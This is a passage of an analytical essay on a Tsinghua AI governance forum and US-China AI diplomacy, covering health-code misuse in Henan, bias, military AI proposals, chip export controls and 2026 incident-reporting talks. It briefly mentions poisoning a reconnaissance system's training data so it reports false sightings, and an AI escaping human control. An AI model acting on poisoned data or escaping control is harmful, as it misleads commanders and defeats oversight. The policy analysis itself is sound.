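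On 24 June an official of the National Health Commission said that health codes should serve only to prevent and control the epidemic (Zhang Zhihao, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*, 2022). Two weeks later, more people connected with the banks reported restrictions, and many said their codes turned green as soon as they called Zhengzhou's service hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The case shows that a handful of people could restrict more than a thousand others and that the victims' main remedy was publicity, but it does not show how common such misuse was across China.

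On 7 December 2022 the central government told local authorities to stop checking health codes in most places, with exceptions such as hospitals, nursing homes and schools. The third forum opened two days later. Trankmann mentioned privacy in her opening speech that day, but not COVID-19 or the codes.

### Who benefits from AI

The 2020 session on the Sustainable Development Goals addressed a different concern, that AI might do little for the people who most needed help. Zeng Yi said that he and his colleagues had analysed more than 8 million papers on AI and computer science and found that only 0.1% really related to the goals (UNDP). That would be roughly 8,000 papers. He called the studies initial, and the percentage depends heavily on what one counts. Computer science includes much basic research, such as work on databases or programming languages, that can serve development without mentioning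 it. The figure is therefore better evidence of what researchers say they are working on than of how useful their work is.

Zeng wanted more publications and more practical cases. Thomas Davin of UNICEF said that about half the world was offline, so the data that AI learns from came largely from rich countries, and "we are teaching machines the problems and assumptions of the rich world." A health program trained on patients in wealthy cities may work badly in a village clinic, and more papers would not fix that. Zhu Xufeng, who directed Tsinghua's institute for the SDGs, added that the goals affect one another, so it was a mistake to consider AI's effect on each separately.

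The 2021 climate panel illustrated his point. According to UNDP, its members discussed using AI to measure and reduce carbon emissions, as well as the energy that data centres use and the environmental damage that AI can make worse. Trankmann said that year that AI can make wind power more attractive by improving forecasts of turbine output. Neither account compares AI's environmental benefits with its harms.

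Trankmann also cited an estimate that China and North America could account for up to 70% of AI's global economic impact by 2030. She feared a "digital underclass" within countries as basic services moved online and people without the skills to use them fell behind, and she asked for investment in education and digital infrastructure. UNDP was developing an assessment to help identify gaps in policies, planning, staff and tools (UNDP). The panel on unequal capabilities also wanted more representation for developing countries. Training and equipment alone would not give a country a say in how others design the AI systems it buys.

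### The cross-cultural workshops

Trust between cultures was another of the forum's topics in 2021. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* describes a workshop from a related series, held on 4 December 2021, the forum's opening day. I-AIIG lists two of the workshop's organisers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, as partners of that year's forum. The workshop was probably the forum's session on that topic under another name, but its organisers do not mention the forum.

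The link is weaker for 2022. The research centre was again a partner of the forum (I-AIIG), but its page on *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* gives no date and does not mention Tsinghua's event. The workshop's speakers came from countries including Brazil, Russia, Malaysia and South Africa, and were asked which values their countries shared and which principles were unique to each. It is safer to treat the workshop as a separate meeting and not to count its speakers as the forum's.

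### Bias and power

In each of her three speeches, Trankmann said that algorithms can pick up the biases of the people who program them, which makes bias sound like something better programmers could avoid. However, the examples she gave in 2022 mostly concern data.

Amazon had reportedly abandoned a recruitment program in 2018 because it rated men above women for technical jobs. Men had held most of those jobs before, and the program learned to repeat that pattern from old hiring records. A programmer with no prejudice could have produced the same result from those records. Her medical example was computer-aided diagnosis, which may be less accurate for women because the systems have learned from too few female patients. More data from women could correct that. Amazon would instead have needed to change what its program was learning to imitate, because more of its old hiring records would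 only have reinforced the pattern.

Her third example was credit. The non-profit Women's World Banking had found in 2021 that AI credit ratings were likely to discriminate against women, which could widen a $17 billion gap in lending. Trankmann added that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had reported a limit on his Apple Card ten times higher than his wife's, even though they shared a bank account. That story is weaker evidence because it concerns one couple, and New York's financial regulator had reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination in the card's lending.

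Other speakers came closer to treating bias as a question of power. Haoliang Xu said in 2021 that AI was only as good as its data, the people who deploy it and the standards that govern it, which puts some of the responsibility on whoever chooses to use a system. That year's panel on social justice discussed discrimination by gender and ethnicity and looked for ways different disciplines could work together against it. The panel on the Metaverse addressed power most directly, considering how virtual worlds might change rights and relations between people, and then the structure of society outside them. But those worlds barely existed, and power is easier to discuss in a hypothetical system than in one the host country's officials are using.

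When speakers talked about power over existing technology, they mostly meant the gap between rich and poor countries. Hochschild's warning about political surveillance was an exception, and Trankmann wanted the media to make people more aware of their rights. In the recorded speeches, speakers said much less about how citizens could challenge their own government's decisions.

The depositors in Henan needed limits on who could change a code and for what reason. Better data would not have helped them, because the software carried out officials' instructions. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the codes should be temporary and that the authorities should delete the data one month after collecting it.

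## Rivalry between the United States and China, military AI and safety

The 2020 session on AI and international security grew out of more than a year of private talks led by Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution. The two gave the keynotes on the evening of 18 December, a day after publishing their conclusions from the talks.

### The dialogue behind the session

CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute (an American think tank) and the Minderoo Foundation (an Australian charity) ran the talks. Experts from China and the United States met for a day in Beijing in October 2019 and for another in Munich in February 2020. They held the third meeting online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. The participants kept the discussions confidential until Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*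 (Fu and Allen, 2020), which contains an essay by each author.

Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, wrote that the two governments had no sustained dialogue on AI and national security. He saw a worsening "security dilemma", in which each country's preparations to defend itself give the other a reason to arm. Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, argued that the two powers could not avoid conflict and should deal with each other through "a partnership of rivals". He presented the talks as a way to do this, though he was not a neutral observer, since he edits Noema and co-founded the institute. He also raised the use of AI in nuclear command and control, which neither essay discusses.

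The programme published by I-AIIG (2020) lists speakers from three of the four organisers at the December session. The other two panellists were an engineer from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company, and Li Chijiang of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The programme does not include the titles of the talks, so the essays are the best evidence of the two keynote speakers' views that week.

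### What Fu and Allen proposed

Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was unachievable and their military use "all but inevitable". She wanted countries instead to apply existing international law to the weapons and to cooperate on preventing accidents and escalation. She also warned that if another country contaminated the data used to train a reconnaissance system, the system might report things that were not there, and commanders who trusted it might move their forces in response.

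The Chinese participants proposed grading weapons by autonomy on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated, with labels similar to those engineers use for self-driving cars. Negotiators could then attach a rule to each level, such as requiring a commander to approve every strike by a weapon above level two. Fu did not say where such a line should fall. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a software update could change a weapon's level without changing anything an inspector could see.

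She also proposed that countries prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", but she wrote that current AI methods cannot reproduce the human sense of responsibility. Read literally, the ban would cover every AI system that advises a commander, which doesn't fit with her acceptance that armies will use AI. She may have meant only systems whose designers had ignored risk.

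Allen's main argument was that governments still had time to agree on limits for AI weapons, because most were immature. He expected armed forces to resist giving anything up once they had paid for the systems and written them into their plans. With cyberspace, governments had begun to debate rules only after they and others had built and exploited the networks.

| Question in the dialogue | Fu's essay | Allen's essay |
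|---|---|---|
| Which targets should be off limits? | Limit the damage from strikes and protect civilians | Asks about "AI-free zones" but reports no answer |
| What should humans decide? | Set a threshold for human involvement and respect commanders' initiative | Keep "appropriate human oversight or control" |
| What limits should apply to data? | Collect it lawfully, label it accurately and check it for contamination | Asks whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data |
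| How should norms develop? | Start official talks on international norms and exchange documents | Hold more talks, official and unofficial, and agree on practical steps before deployment |

Both sides agreed that AI weapons must comply with international law and stay under human oversight, and that the talks should continue. Both worried that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected ways, and that the systems' speed could turn a small clash into a large one. According to Allen, they therefore agreed on more testing and more research into AI whose decisions people can explain.

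Despite the shared language, Fu and Allen differed in some ways. For Fu, proportionality mostly meant that a state defending itself should match its response to the scale of the attack. Allen paired it with distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. In that context, proportionality usually means that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. A small retaliatory strike could satisfy Fu's rule and still cause excessive civilian harm. They also wrote from different positions. Allen stressed that the findings were the experts' own, whereas Fu listed Chinese government initiatives and wrote that "China is ready to work with the U.S."

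Zheng's South China Morning Post report seems to combine remarks from different occasions. Fu proposed an international governance committee at the forum's morning plenary, not in the security session. Zheng took the proposal from the transcript of a speech at Tsinghua that Friday, and UNDP places it in her plenary talk. Allen's remark that the two countries need not return to Cold War brinkmanship appears almost word for word in his essay and probably comes from there, although he may have repeated it in his keynote.

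### Competition and export controls

Allen thought it was an advantage that two countries led the field, because an agreement between them would cover much of it. In his keynote to UNDP's session on the SDGs, Max Tegmark gave a reason for countries that lead, or hope to, to accept limits: "We’re either going to all win together, or all lose together." He said AI could make every nation healthier and wealthier, as long as they avoided conflict.

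If Tegmark is right, each country does best by cooperating, provided it trusts the other to do the same, and the remaining problem is how to build that trust. But if a lead in AI brings a lasting military advantage, a country may gain by pressing ahead whatever its rival does. Tegmark's argument is strongest for dangers that would hit everyone, such as an AI system that nobody can control, and weaker for ordinary military competition, where one side can win.

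Zeng, who moderated the forum's safety session, made a related argument in an essay a month later. He denied that AI development was a zero-sum game and objected to attempts to isolate some countries from the field. He thought that sharing results was the fastest way to make progress, even in basic research on algorithms, which governments treat as a key area of competition. That is a good argument about science as a whole, but a government worried about a rival's army may accept slower progress for everyone to stay ahead.

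Chinese officials expressed the complaint about isolation more diplomatically. In 2021 Wang Yongqing called for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory digital development environment", according to a Tsinghua University report in which he names no country. Hochschild had warned in 2020 that technology was becoming a battleground for the major powers.

American policy was an obvious target of the phrase. In 2019 the United States had put SenseTime, whose co-founder was on the 2020 programme, on an export blacklist, so American companies needed a licence to sell it technology. On 10 December 2021, six days after Wang spoke, the US Treasury also banned American investment in the company. The Treasury accused SenseTime of enabling human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and postponed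 its stock market listing.

On 7 October 2022, two months before the third forum, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to China as a whole. Earlier measures had mostly singled out companies. The department argued that China used such technology to develop advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The same chip can train a medical program or a targeting system, and a seller cannot monitor its use after delivery. Limiting where chips go is therefore simpler than limiting how buyers use them, and the policy discriminates between countries.

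Nobody from the US government was on the 2020 programme to make this case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of it in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. In his view, China's chip industry was probably "many years behind". If he is right, the controls may be preserving the American lead while giving China a stronger reason to end its dependence on American suppliers.

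### Military AI in December 2021

Ma Shengkun, the foreign ministry's arms control official, told the 2021 forum that governments should regulate the military uses of AI. He also made points about international law, ethics, technical evaluation and shared governance. The university's English report presents these as advice on AI in general, while the Chinese account that CNA translated presents them as recommendations for regulating military AI. The Chinese version is more plausible, given his job and what his ministry did next.

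Nine days after the forum opened, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the country's first position paper on military AI at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In the paper, China said that all relevant weapons should remain under human control and comply with international humanitarian law, and that no country should use military AI to start a war or "pursue hegemony", or use an advantage in AI to undermine another's sovereignty. China submitted a separate paper, on AI ethics, to a meeting under the same treaty in 2022.

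The passages CNA quotes include no test for what counts as human control. A soldier who approves each target has much more control than one who launches a drone and lets it choose targets, yet a government could describe both as human control. Fu's five levels would have helped negotiators distinguish these cases.

Chinese military writers were discussing the same problem. CNA, an American defence research organisation, summarised an article on a Chinese military website that recommended that drones at sea be able to act independently if they lost contact with other forces. An article in the army's official newspaper predicted that machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans would keep responsibility for planning, final decisions and overall command. Such articles are not official doctrine, but they show why a general promise of human control was easier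 to make than a detailed one, since a drone that must wait for orders cannot act once an enemy jams its radio.

China also used the weapons paper to object to technology controls, asking other countries to stop "overstretching the notion of national security" and to remove man-made barriers in science and technology. China saw this objection as relevant to a paper on fair rules, but the United States was unlikely to agree because it considered some of those barriers protection against Chinese military AI.

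### Safety and the risks of advanced AI

The last session of the 2020 forum was about "Security and Safety of Data and AI". In English, security usually means protection against attackers, and safety means preventing harm from a system's own failures. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, which may be one reason the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence put them in one session.

Its keynote speakers were Vincent Müller, Roman Yampolskiy and Danit Gal of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre. Müller had surveyed AI researchers on when machines might match human abilities. Yampolskiy had argued earlier in 2020 that people may be unable to control a highly advanced AI. His entry in I-AIIG's programme is in the past tense ("commented on the future of AI"), so someone probably edited it after he spoke. The panellists came from the research institute of the internet company Tencent, a university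 centre for internet law and the security company Qihoo 360, so much of the discussion was probably about data protection and cybersecurity.

The session took up 90 of the forum's 795 scheduled minutes, or about 11%, less than half the time given to COVID-19. The session also covered data security, so advanced AI almost certainly took up less than 11% of the forum, even counting Tegmark's keynote in another session. The topics on record for 2021 ranged from climate to the Metaverse, but none was specifically about the risks of advanced AI.

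OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the third forum opened, too late to shape its programme. In December 2023 the forum included a separate event on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform many different tasks. Concordia AI chaired the event. Thirteen guests took part, and the speakers included people from Anthropic and xAI, which were building such models. Zhang Bo, who had spoken at the 2020 plenary, gave the opening remarks.

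The discussion was more concrete than anything on record from the first three editions. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic explained his company's safety levels, which require stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. Participants strongly agreed that developers should test models for dangerous abilities, but noted that the tests had serious limits. Zhou Bowen of Tsinghua said models should be governed from design to retirement, partly because of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. He predicted that aligning a model with human values would eventually take more computing power than training it.

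In his 2021 essay, Zeng had argued that a worldwide community could find and repair the flaws in open-source AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge now warned, however, that the most capable models might be unsuitable for open release. Repairing flaws in the code does not help when a model is dangerous because of its capabilities, since anyone who has downloaded it can still use them.

At this event, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said that geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate AI too little. She and Chen Qi of CISS wanted politicians to talk less about export controls and more about common interests. Concordia AI reports a consensus that even speculative risks from frontier AI could not be ignored. A safety organisation ran the event and chose the topic, so that consensus is weak evidence of opinion at the forum as a whole.

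### From the forum to official talks

Three speakers from the 2020 forum, Xue Lan, Tegmark and Zeng Yi, appeared together on 30 April 2026 at a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them along with the AI researcher David Krueger. In the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue calls international efforts fragmented and blames geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks.

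Xue also rejected the idea that China and the United States were in an AI race, because a breakthrough could put companies from other countries in the lead. That may happen, but it would not stop the two governments from acting as if they were racing now. His other argument was closer to Tegmark's from 2020: "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." He suggested that the two countries cooperate on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

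The US and Chinese governments were about to take up part of that agenda. Their officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials supported the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses, a reason that would hold even if neither side trusted the other.

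On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's presidency. During Xi's state visit that week, the two sides agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

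An incident channel needs rules about what counts as an incident. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda from an account linked to Chinese state television, the United States and China still had to define a major risk and a serious loss of control. They also had to agree on how quickly to report an incident, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. Failure to report may be the hardest issue to settle, because companies and armed forces have reasons to hide their failures.

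Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be close to what Fu and Allen had recommended six years earlier, but the evidence for the agreement is mostly his statement. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. By contrast, both governments had announced the agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

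Bessent also varied his wording, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. Under the second, narrower wording, a person might have to order an attack but could let a machine choose the individual targets.

In an article for Caixin on 24 November, the law scholar Gilad Abiri called for the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Its caption still gave November as the date for the next round, but by early December there was no sign that it had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
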